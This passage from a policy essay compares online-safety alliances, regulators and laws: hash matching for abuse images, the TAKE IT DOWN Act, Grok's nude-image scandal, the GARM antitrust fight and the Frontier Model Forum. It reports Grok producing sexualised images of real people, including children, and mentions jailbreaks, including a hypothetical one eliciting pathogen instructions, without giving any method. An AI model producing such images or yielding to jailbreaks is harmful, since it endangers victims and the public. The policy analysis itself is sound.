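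A company can reject a measure in the codes, but it then has to show that it meets its duty in some other way, whereas a company could decline the IWF's hash list without giving a reason. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Card processors put similar pressure on Pornhub's owner, but did so voluntarily.

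### Intimate images and StopNCII

The newest of these rules to take effect concerns intimate images, including AI-generated fakes, shared without the consent of the person shown. Victims could already use StopNCII, a free service that SWGfL, a British charity, launched in 2021 with Meta's support. Software on the victim's phone or computer computes a hash of a picture they select, and only the hash leaves the device. Companies receive the hash only if they have joined StopNCII, and they compare it with what their users upload. NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for people who were under 18 in the picture.

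In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services match hashes of intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets StopNCII's database as the minimum standard. The measure took effect on 30 September. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* list the services it covers. A service at high risk of intimate image abuse is covered if it is mainly a pornography site, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. Large services are also covered at medium risk. The measure therefore applies to high-risk pornography and file-sharing sites of any size, and small sites of these kinds are among the services that voluntary alliances have found hardest to recruit.

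StopNCII's hashes are less reliable evidence of illegality than the IWF's. An IWF analyst has looked at each picture on its list, but nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures behind its hashes, and a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Ofcom allows for this by treating a match as a reason for the service to judge whether the picture is illegal. A small site with few moderators may be tempted to delete every match without making that judgement.

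Ofcom opened an enforcement programme three weeks before the deadline. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII, several others had blocked British visitors, and Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography sites. The adoptions are good evidence of enforcement power, since StopNCII had been free for almost five years and these services took it up only when the law was about to require something like it. However, Ofcom does not say exactly how many services were adopting it, and some may already have been planning to join.

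Blocking British visitors is a poorer result. It keeps the pictures from most people in Britain, but the site still shows them to everyone else, and a victim's former partner can get round the block with software that disguises their location.

### Terrorist content and crises

On 16 November 2026 the government laid a wider set of measures before Parliament. They extend hash matching for CSAM to more pornography sites and introduce it for terrorist material. Services should also ban users who share CSAM and stop them from returning, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The IWF said its evidence had helped shape the codes. It failed to win a formal role when Parliament debated the Act but has since had some influence over what the Act requires in practice.

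The department describes matching as a way to remove material without anyone having to see it first. That is reasonable for a verified list of CSAM but riskier for terrorist content, whose legality depends more on context. A legal duty to match also gives companies a new reason to remove doubtful posts, so errors in a shared database could matter more than they did when matching was optional.

The crisis protocols of GIFCT and the Christchurch Call have followed a similar path. In June 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that services prepare their own crisis protocols, and that some keep a dedicated channel open for the police, according to its *Statement* (2026) on crisis response.

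Ofcom also has a stronger power that it has been slow to bring into use. It can issue a Technology Notice requiring a company to deal with terrorist content or child sexual abuse when Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2025). A notice can specify accredited detection technology, and Ofcom published its decisions on accreditation only in May 2026.

### Fines, and promises to a regulator

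The clearest case of a penalty accompanied by a change of conduct concerns children's access to pornography rather than illegal images. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information. Ofcom (2026) reports that the site has introduced age checks. The £30,000 fine is small, but without such penalties a company could defeat an investigation by not responding.

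Ofcom also accepts promises, but its dealings with X show how these differ from promises to an alliance. X had left GIFCT and the EU's disinformation code, but in May 2026 it gave Ofcom commitments on illegal hate and terrorist content, including a 48-hour target for dealing with reports from British users. It also agreed to withhold in Britain any accounts run by terrorist organisations banned there, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, according to Ofcom (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that, after the first set of figures, Ofcom acknowledged that X was responding faster but said it was still concerned. Ofcom can check the data against X's commitments and open an investigation if X falls short, whereas GIFCT had neither such data nor the power to investigate when X left.

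### Australia's codes and the problem of withdrawal

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives the industry the first chance to write its own rules. Trade bodies draft codes, and eSafety decides whether each is good enough to register. A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help draft it. In 2023 eSafety registered six codes and refused two, one for messaging services and one for websites, apps and file storage, because it thought neither committed companies firmly enough to detecting known CSAM. It wrote its own standards for both groups, which took effect on 22 December 2024. They require companies to detect and remove known CSAM where technically feasible, and the maximum penalty at the time was A$49.5 million.

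In Australia, the regulator can refuse a weak code from a trade body and write the text itself, which gives the industry a reason to offer more. In a voluntary alliance, companies have no duty unless they agree on a text, so the members can settle on whatever the least willing company accepts.

eSafety has enforced the law partly through warnings. In September 2025 it formally warned a British-based company whose "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs, had been used on Australian schoolchildren. The company withdrew the services from Australia that November. They remained available to users elsewhere, as do the sites that block British visitors.

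In October 2026 the government proposed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care bill, which would require social media, games, apps and AI chatbots to build in safety measures and assess foreseeable risks to users every year. Services would have to protect under-18s from abuse, bullying, pornography and content that promotes eating disorders or hostility to women. Users could switch off the algorithms that recommend content. Communications minister Anika Wells wants Parliament to pass the bill by the end of 2026, and it would take effect a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Australia seeks global alliance to fight Big Tech on child harms* (2026).

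eSafety would enforce the duty, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million. Under Britain's 10% rule, any company with revenue above about A$1.1 billion could face a bigger fine than that. The Australian Greens want fines to depend on global revenue and want people who suffer harm to be able to sue, and Wells has said that she will consider both.

Wells is also trying to form a coalition of countries that would adopt basic online safety standards, with the Australian bill as a possible template. She has spoken to ministers in Malaysia, the Philippines, New Zealand, Canada, Sweden and Britain, among others. She argues that the companies are so powerful that it will take "a coalition of lawmakers working together across the globe". So far she has described only talks, and the coalition has no published text or list of members.

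The idea does address the problem of withdrawal. Suppose a service would have to spend £3 million a year to comply with a common standard. If only Australia adopts the standard, and the service earns £2 million a year there, leaving is more profitable than complying. If seven countries that together bring in £15 million a year adopt it, complying is more profitable. The coalition would need no power to punish anyone, provided that each member passed and enforced its own law. A shared declaration without those laws would not change the calculation.

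Four of the five governments that wrote the Voluntary Principles in 2020 are leading or taking part in these talks. The fifth, the United States, has rebuked Australia over the plan, fearing it will spread restrictions on American companies. Australia is also finding strict laws hard to enforce at home. Wells expects legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube over alleged breaches of the country's social media ban for under-16s.

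### The American removal duty

The United States has also legislated on intimate images, but it requires platforms to respond to victims rather than search for the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to offer a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The platform duties began on 19 May 2026, a year after President Trump signed the Act, and each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

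This design avoids most of the constitutional problem with compulsory scanning, because a platform acts on a complaint from the person in the picture. It also means the image has usually been online for a while before anyone reports it. A victim can use both systems, sending a hash to StopNCII to catch future uploads at member companies and sending a removal request to any platform that already shows the picture.

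| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they have to do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's intimate-image measure, from September 2026 | Certain high-risk services, and large services at medium risk | Match uploads against hashes, or show that other measures work | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| eSafety's standards, from December 2024 | Messaging services, websites, apps and file storage | Detect and remove known CSAM where technically feasible | A$49.5 million when they began |
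| Australia's Digital Duty of Care, a bill | Social media, games, apps and AI chatbots | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks every year | A$109.2 million |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties from May 2026 | Platforms that host users' posts | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | $53,088 per violation |

The FTC enforces the platform duties. Before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The FTC announced that a day after the deadline it had warned 12 "nudify" companies that appeared to have no process for removal requests. Outsiders can easily see that kind of failure, but it is harder to catch a platform that has a form and takes five days to act, because only the company and the victim know. The FTC has set up a website where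 victims can report such failures, and it suggests in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that platforms give each request a number. These first steps were reminders and warnings, so they don't yet show how a large platform behaves when the FTC seeks a penalty.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object that the removal duty will lead platforms to take down lawful speech. The Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, and sets no penalty for a false request. If a moderator thinks there is a 5% chance that a reported picture falls under the Act, the expected cost of leaving it up would be about $2,650 if the FTC pursued every violation, and about $27 if it pursued one in a hundred. Even $27 is more than a single post is worth to most platforms, while deleting the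 picture costs almost nothing.

A politician could use this against an embarrassing but lawful picture. Critics also fear that a government could enforce the Act mainly against platforms it dislikes, and Trump added to this fear in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself. Supporters reply that a picture can spread widely in two days and that a slower process would mostly help the people who post such material. Platforms do seem to have an incentive to delete too much, but a penalty for knowingly false requests and a right for the poster to object would reduce it without lengthening the 48 hours.

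The largest American sum came from claims by states over social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to US$18 billion to settle them and to add safeguards such as limits on young people's scrolling time, The Straits Times reports. Like the FTC, the states could rely on the courts, but their agreement binds one company rather than an industry.

### An alliance of regulators

The Global Online Safety Regulators Network, formed in November 2022, differs from the nine alliances in that its members are regulators with legal powers in their own countries. In November 2025 they came from Australia, Britain, Fiji, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa and South Korea, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Niamh Hodnett appointed Chair of Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2025). More than 20 other organisations are observers, including WeProtect, which has no legal powers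 of its own.

The network can't fine a company, and its position statements don't bind its own members. It is useful mainly because it makes the members' separate powers more effective. IRIS Merlin reports that members plan to coordinate the questions they ask companies, so that answers can be compared across countries, and to agree on reasonable steps against particular harms. If a company tells the Irish regulator that it cannot measure something but gives the Australian regulator a figure, the regulators should be more likely to notice the discrepancy. Any penalty would still be imposed under each regulator's own law.

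Cooperation has limits because the laws behind it differ. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network compared its members' legal remits in its *GOSRN Position Statement on Regulatory Coherence* (2024) and acknowledged that their rules diverge in some ways. RPC's *Global regulatory network signals intent with Position Statement on age assurance* argues that closer alignment would leave services less room to rely on weaker regimes. Wells's coalition had the same purpose. However, regulators can only align how they apply laws that their parliaments have passed. That list also had no American member, although most of the largest platforms are American.

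In July 2026 the Global Online Safety Regulators Network set out a common understanding of how to supervise platforms. Its *Position Statement* (2026) defines supervision to include both resolving issues voluntarily and intervening where appropriate. Ofcom's dealings with X over hate and terrorist content fit this definition.

### Who could make Grok change

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and the victims included children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 CSAM images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a sample. X was a member of Lantern by September 2026, but expelling it would have cut it off from other companies' signals without changing its image tool. Governments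 and courts could threaten X with stronger penalties.

| Who acted | When (2026) | What it could do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | 10–16 January | Cut off access to Grok | All three lifted their blocks by early February, after promises from X |
| Ofcom | 12 January | Fine X or seek a court order against it | No decision by mid-October |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | Enforce state law | X announced new limits within hours |
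| European Commission | Late January | Fine X under the DSA | No decision by early December |
| Amsterdam District Court | 26 March | Order a stop, with daily penalties | An immediate ban on undressing people who live in the Netherlands |

X first restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing for all users, paying or not, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. By then two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened a case, the European Commission had criticised xAI, and California had announced an investigation a few hours earlier. The timing strongly suggests that government pressure worked, but it can't show which government mattered most. American federal law was of little use, because the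 TAKE IT DOWN Act's platform duties did not take effect for another four months.

The blocks put pressure on X at once, without waiting for an investigation. X met Malaysian officials on 21 January, and the Philippines lifted its block the same day after checking xAI's safeguards, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed at the start of February, on condition that it could suspend Grok again if it found violations, as RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports. X had announced its main restriction a week before the first block ended, so the governments may have gained little that X had not already conceded. A block also cuts off every lawful use of the chatbot, and a government could use the same power against a service that merely criticised it.

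The change was incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The deepfakes remained even though SpaceX, by then Grok's parent company, had estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing.

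The Online Safety Act limited what Ofcom could pursue. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, as Digital Policy Alert records, so its case is against X, where people shared the images. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom arranged to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, which is a much stronger check than a company's written answers. Its inquiries also found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom dropped the children's duties from the case to concentrate on illegal content.

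The Amsterdam court was much quicker. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. It applied on 19 February and won 35 days later. X and xAI each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance. The order meets all three tests because it sets a specific duty, Offlimits has strong reason to watch for breaches, and the penalty follows without a new investigation. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. But the penalty is capped at €10 million, which a defendant would reach after 100 days, and that is small beside SpaceX's own estimate of its legal risk.

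The EU already had a law that applied, the DSA. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three yearly risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. The Commission had a duty to enforce the law against X from the beginning, but after ten months it had not done so. It still had not decided the case when the EU's separate ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. In Britain, the problem was partly a gap in the law, since Ofcom could not pursue xAI, and Parliament has since banned nudification tools.

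## How an alliance lost its power: the advertisers' case

The governments and courts that pressed X over Grok could rely on laws. Advertisers who had pressed the company earlier had only their spending to use, though most large social media platforms depend on it. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) tried to organise that pressure, and of the nine alliances it probably had the strongest means of making an outsider change. GARM closed after five years, two days after X sued over an alleged boycott. The defendants won in court almost 20 months later.

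### How the common standard worked

Advertisers buy much of their online space through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, buyers' systems bid within milliseconds, so nobody at the advertiser sees what its advertisement will appear beside. Dove, a soap brand that built its image on "real beauty", once had Facebook advertisements next to content that glorified domestic violence and rape, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *The Delusion of Collusion* (2024).

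The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, set up GARM in 2019 after the Christchurch gunman streamed his attack. The founders included Adidas, Mars, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). GARM grew to more than 110 members, including the platforms, but had only two full-time staff when it closed.

Its main product came from advertising agencies, which buy space on their clients' behalf. Six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings in 2023, or 52%, according to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026). Through their trade association they published a standard in September 2018, and GARM issued its own version two years later. The standard had two parts:

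- The Brand Safety Floor described content that no advertiser should fund, in categories such as terrorism and online piracy.
- The Brand Suitability Framework graded other content in the same categories as low, medium or high risk and left the choice to each advertiser. An airline might avoid news stories about a plane crash, for example, while a clothing brand might not mind them.

Some categories below the floor were much clearer than others. People could usually agree on whether a site offers pirated films, but not on what counts as "insensitive, irresponsible and harmful treatment of debated social issues".

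Platforms built the standard into their advertising systems. Griffin (2023), in *From brand safety to suitability*, describes how Meta and TikTok let advertisers choose between tiers of content, using software from the company Zefr that sorts posts by GARM's categories. Most advertisers probably keep the default tier, so a post outside it can lose much of its advertising without any advertiser having made a decision about that post.

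### Why platforms listened

Advertisers showed in two boycotts that they could put pressure on platforms. In 2017, before GARM existed, large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after their advertisements ran alongside terrorism-related content. In 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, many companies, encouraged by campaign groups such as Color of Change, boycotted Facebook until it improved its rules on hate speech. GARM's contribution was to turn this pressure into terms that platforms could accept.

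That September, after 15 months of talks, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to adopt common definitions of hate speech and other harmful content, according to LBBOnline's *WFA and platforms make major progress to address harmful content* (2020). The Irish Times' *Advertisers strike deal with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter on harmful content* (2020) reports that Mars warned that advertisers might ask lawmakers to intervene if the platforms fell short. But two months earlier, while considering 11 shared definitions, the platforms had maintained their right to define and police hate speech more narrowly, according to Axios' *Advertising giants agree to evaluate mutual definition of hate speech* (2020).

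GARM came close to passing the three tests in its dealings with platforms. Some of its definitions were specific. In April 2021 the WFA published a report comparing seven platforms, which The Drum (2021) described as the first of its kind, so advertisers no longer had to rely on each platform's own sales pitch. A platform that did badly could lose revenue. Meta eventually claimed that Facebook's rules for all users matched or exceeded the floor, meaning that they banned everything below it. According to WFA (2024), the share of advertisements that appeared beside harmful or illegal content fell from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. The WFA published these figures while defending GARM's record, and the platforms had other reasons to improve, including upcoming European laws.

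Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its moderation staff by half. By the following February, more than half of its 1,000 largest advertisers had paused their spending, according to the House Judiciary Committee Democrats. Twitter, by then renamed X, later blamed GARM, but its lawsuit counted only 18 GARM members that stopped advertising and dozens that spent less. Even if every GARM member had left, they would have been little more than a fifth of the 500 or more companies that paused. The count understates GARM's possible influence, since its members included some of the biggest spenders and the agencies that advised many of the others. Still, most of these companies could see what was happening at Twitter without GARM.

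Musk did not give in to the loss of revenue. In November 2023 he crudely told the departing advertisers to go away, and the following summer he sued.

### How GARM closed

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had started investigating GARM in 2023. The committee sent document demands to nine organisations and collected more than 185,000 pages. Its staff report of 10 July 2024 accused GARM of colluding to cut off money from disfavoured content. As evidence, it cited a GARM survey from around the time of Musk's takeover, in which more than 70% of advertisers expected the takeover to be bad for Twitter. According to Webster (2024), in *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*, the committee argued that such information gave companies the confidence to leave without losing ground to competitors.

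X sued the WFA and several of its members on 6 August, and on 8 August the WFA told members that GARM would stop. The WFA said the allegations misconstrued GARM's work and had drained its finances. GARM's director, Rob Rakowitz, had already told the committee that the inquiry was taking up much of his time. The WFA stayed open and fought the case.

A judge dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026. X appealed, but the two sides settled on 29 July, before the appeal was decided. X dropped its claims, and the WFA, despite having won the dismissal, promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). The promise may have seemed a small concession, since GARM had been closed for two years.

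Members also lost less from the closure than it might seem. They already had the definitions, and GroupM, an agency owned by WPP, told business partners four days later that it would keep following them. By then membership brought legal bills and bad publicity, and companies could use the definitions, its main benefit, without belonging.

### The customers' case and the agencies' case

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. X and the FTC both invoked it. X accused advertisers, its own customers, of agreeing to stop buying ads from it, while the FTC accused the ad agencies, which compete with one another for advertisers' business.

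X argued that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to act together (MLex, *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims*, 2025). The defendants replied that X had shown only "mere possibilities of agreement" (MLex, *Advertisers file replies in support of dismissing X Corp.'s US antitrust claims*, 2025). Judge Jane Boyle ruled that X would have no antitrust claim even if its allegations were true, so she did not need to decide who was right about the agreement (MediaPost, *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*).

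Her reason was that X had not suffered antitrust injury, the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent, such as higher prices for consumers. According to a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, X's complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". In her view, a boycott might still have been unlawful if a rival platform had organised it to corner the market, or if a middleman had blocked X from reaching its customers, but X had alleged neither. Advertisers ran GARM for their own purposes, so a refusal by GARM amounted to a refusal by the customers themselves.

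Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, which reproduces long parts of the ruling, takes it as confirming that advertisers made their decisions independently. The extracts do not support this, because the judge described advertisers pursuing "collective interests". Her ruling means that X was the wrong party to complain about a boycott by its customers, and it does not settle whether a boycott took place.

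The ruling might not have survived the appeal. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argued that the court had defined antitrust injury too narrowly. When members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, Yun wrote, they harm that partner directly, whether or not the partner's competitors are involved. The case settled before the appeal court could rule on his argument.

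The FTC filed its own case against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu on 15 April 2026, less than three weeks after the dismissal, and eight states joined it. In the FTC's account, agencies used to compete by offering clients different balances of safety, reach and cost. In 2017, for example, Omnicom was weighing risk against cost separately for each client. With a common floor, an agency could exclude a large group of news sites without worrying that a rival would offer those readers to the same client for less, so clients reached fewer people and publishers lost income.

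The FTC accepted that brands may want to avoid pornography, crime and terrorism. It objected to the floor's treatment of lawful speech, especially "misinformation", which GARM added as a category in June 2022. A 2020 draft of changes mentioned abortion, gun control and immigration. Rakowitz suggested extending the definition of misinformation to "willfully misleading" content and gave Breitbart, a conservative website, as an example. He had also reminded the agencies of the first rule of Fight Club, which is not to talk about Fight Club. The remark may have been a joke, but it is damaging in an antitrust complaint because it suggests secrecy.

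House Judiciary Committee Democrats had set out the opposing case in December 2024. GARM's framework was voluntary and named no platform or publisher, and advertisers could use as much of it as they liked. Companies that all dislike appearing beside hate speech will tend to leave the same platform without any agreement. Platforms also benefited, because they had struggled to satisfy advertisers who each used different definitions. The two sides differ most on this last point. The FTC treats the earlier variety of definitions as competition that the agencies suppressed, whereas the Democrats treat it as confusion that GARM cleared up.

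The emails are good evidence that the agencies coordinated on the floor, since one of their executives wrote of having to "become one voice", but they are weaker evidence of harm. Late in 2019, more than a year after the agencies published the floor, Publicis was planning a guidebook with "a lot more action" than WPP's, which suggests that the agencies still competed on safety. The FTC also points out that advertising sales fell sharply at conservative publishers while GARM was changing its definitions, but other things could explain that timing.

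No trial tested any of this, as the three agencies settled on the day the FTC sued, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the orders. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, and a September 2025 order tied to a merger already covered Omnicom and IPG, so all six groups are under orders. In the week after the April settlements, the FTC also dropped its document demands to three organisations that track misinformation and had sued it for retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

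The orders pass the three tests far more clearly than GARM did. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) forbids Dentsu to agree with other agencies to restrict business with any publisher over its news or political commentary. Dentsu may not steer clients' money by political viewpoint unless a client expressly asks, and it cannot offer one client's political exclusion list to another. A monitor will check compliance for five years. Dentsu pays the monitor, but the FTC's staff must approve the appointment. The order lasts ten years, and the FTC can ask a court to hold Dentsu in contempt.

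### Whether independence protects an alliance

A Section 1 case requires an agreement, so an alliance has an obvious defence if each member decides for itself. Rakowitz seems to have understood this. He told one advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member", and he advised another, who asked about Twitter, to talk to the company directly. But the House Judiciary Committee's *How GARM's Advertising Cartel Helped Corporations Collude with Foreign Governments* (2025) alleges that GARM prepared joint statements for its members that called for a boycott of Twitter.

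No court ruled on the defence. It might have succeeded eventually, but GARM still faced the cost of the inquiry and the prospect of a lawsuit. Such a defence protects an alliance only if the alliance can afford to keep going until a court accepts it.

The same freedom clearly did weaken GARM's hold on its members. In the week GARM closed, researchers found many WFA brands still buying space below the floor, according to Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*. The agencies had foreseen the problem in 2019, when someone at GroupM compared their own brand safety group to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". An alliance that penalised members for buying below the floor would have had more power, but it would also have given X and the FTC much better evidence of an agreement.

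GARM's power over platforms depended less on discipline. Suppose a platform earns £1 billion a year from advertising, its large advertisers spend £3 million each, and the moderation they want would cost £20 million. The platform can ignore one departure, but if seven advertisers leave, it loses £21 million and would do better to comply. An agreement among the advertisers would guarantee seven departures, but competition law forbids it. Shared definitions and a published comparison make it more likely, though not certain, that seven companies will make the same decision in the same month. Most of GARM's influence probably worked this way, which is why its critics and defenders could disagree about whether the same conduct involved an agreement.

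### What set GARM apart

Letting members make their own decisions does not seem to determine whether an alliance faces an antitrust case. The schemes against CSAM and terrorist content leave decisions to their members, as GARM did, but none of them seems to have faced a case comparable to GARM's.

| Scheme | Who decides | What it targets | Who loses revenue when members act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARM | Each advertiser, often through an agency | Harmful content, some of it lawful political speech | Platforms and news publishers |
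| IWF's lists | Each company | CSAM | Sites that host it |
| GIFCT's database | Each company | Terrorist content, some of it lawful in some countries | Hardly anyone |
| Lantern | Each company, after its own review | Child sexual exploitation | Offenders who sell abuse material |

The nature of the material is the most obvious alternative explanation, and the GARM case supports it. The floor covered terrorism and piracy as well as misinformation, and the same agencies agreed on all of them in the same way. But the FTC objected to the political categories, and its order against Dentsu restricts agreements with other agencies only where they concern news and political or social commentary. Agencies that jointly refused to fund sites with CSAM would apparently not break that part of the order.

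An alliance's legal risk probably also depends on who loses money. GIFCT's database includes a great deal of material that glorifies terrorism, some of which would be lawful in the United States, but the people who post it rarely have revenue to lose or lawyers to recover it. GARM's opponents included one of the world's richest men and publishers with allies in Congress. Because only one alliance has been taken to court, nobody can say how much of the difference came from targeting lawful speech and how much from facing a wealthy plaintiff. Either way, an alliance that starts with illegal material and then expands into contested speech takes on a legal risk that its original work did not carry.

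Proskauer, a law firm, advises companies in industry initiatives to make competitively sensitive decisions separately. It warns that the FTC's theory could apply to rivals in finance, insurance or technology who agree on an ethical standard that shuts out particular businesses. Some people in advertising had already concluded that joint standards were legally risky. In September 2024 Dentsu announced a successor to GARM, then abandoned it after the House committee contacted the company, according to MediaPost's *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments*.

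### When a government leaves

An alliance can also weaken because a government stops supporting it, as New Zealand did when it ended its funding for the Christchurch Call. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, listed in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*. They include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, the Global Counterterrorism Forum, and the UN office on violence against children. None of the nine alliances is on the list, but the administration's review was still going on.

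The order did not complete the withdrawals. Nine days later, Linzer and Bhatia (2026) noted in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* that each departure would require procedural steps and that the announcement might prove symbolic. The United States did follow through on leaving the Freedom Online Coalition, giving formal notice in a letter to Switzerland, the chair, on 10 February (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). For UN bodies, withdrawal under the order means ending participation or funding only as far as the law permits.

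The coalition has more than 40 member countries and will continue. It never had enforcement power, so the United States faced no penalty for leaving. It did lose influence over the government with the most authority over the largest platforms. Linzer and Bhatia, who work for an American digital rights group, describe how campaigners used the coalition's advisory network to press American officials for human rights safeguards in a UN treaty on cybercrime. Campaigners can still press the other members, but those governments cannot pass laws governing American companies in the United States.

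The administration has also acted against individuals. In December 2025 it decided to revoke the US visas of several prominent Europeans over their work on platform governance. A foreign official or researcher who joins such an effort now has to consider the risk of losing a visa, even if the alliance is not on any list.

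## Frontier AI coalitions under the same tests

The administration that took the United States out of the Freedom Online Coalition has sponsored a voluntary agreement on frontier AI, which six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. AI developers had already founded a joint forum, made pledges in Washington and Seoul, and begun planning a self-regulator. Governments have linked their AI testing institutes, and the EU and California have written some of the companies' promises into law.

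### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is the closest AI equivalent of the Tech Coalition. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It works mainly on the risk that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For membership, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can be some months behind the leader and still qualify.

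Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, and to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. The second requirement is more demanding than anything GIFCT asks for, because a company that takes it seriously will sometimes lose money. But applicants submit their evidence to a body run by their competitors, and outsiders don't see it. The criteria also include no consequence for a member whose reviews never delay a release.

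The Forum's main tool is an agreement to share information, which all its members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help someone make a weapon or could act autonomously in dangerous ways

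The Frontier Model Forum's information sharing works much like Lantern. If one company finds a jailbreak that makes its model give instructions for growing a pathogen, the others can test the same prompt on their own models before an attacker does. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and that the Forum has used the material to write guidance on questions that could come from either a researcher or a terrorist, but it gives no figures. The Tech Coalition publishes how many signals pass through Lantern and how many participants failed to contribute, whereas nobody outside the Forum can tell whether all six members share information or only two.

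The Forum has not published the agreement. Its director, Chris Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* as a voluntary side agreement. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief had made a similar case for legal protections a month earlier. This caution is understandable after GARM, and chatbot subscribers have since sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

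On the public evidence, the agreement fails all three tests. A member could in theory lose access to the others' warnings, but a large developer has its own staff looking for jailbreaks and would probably find many anyway. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-member companies, which would make the exchange more useful but reduce what a member loses by leaving.

### A self-regulator without a statute

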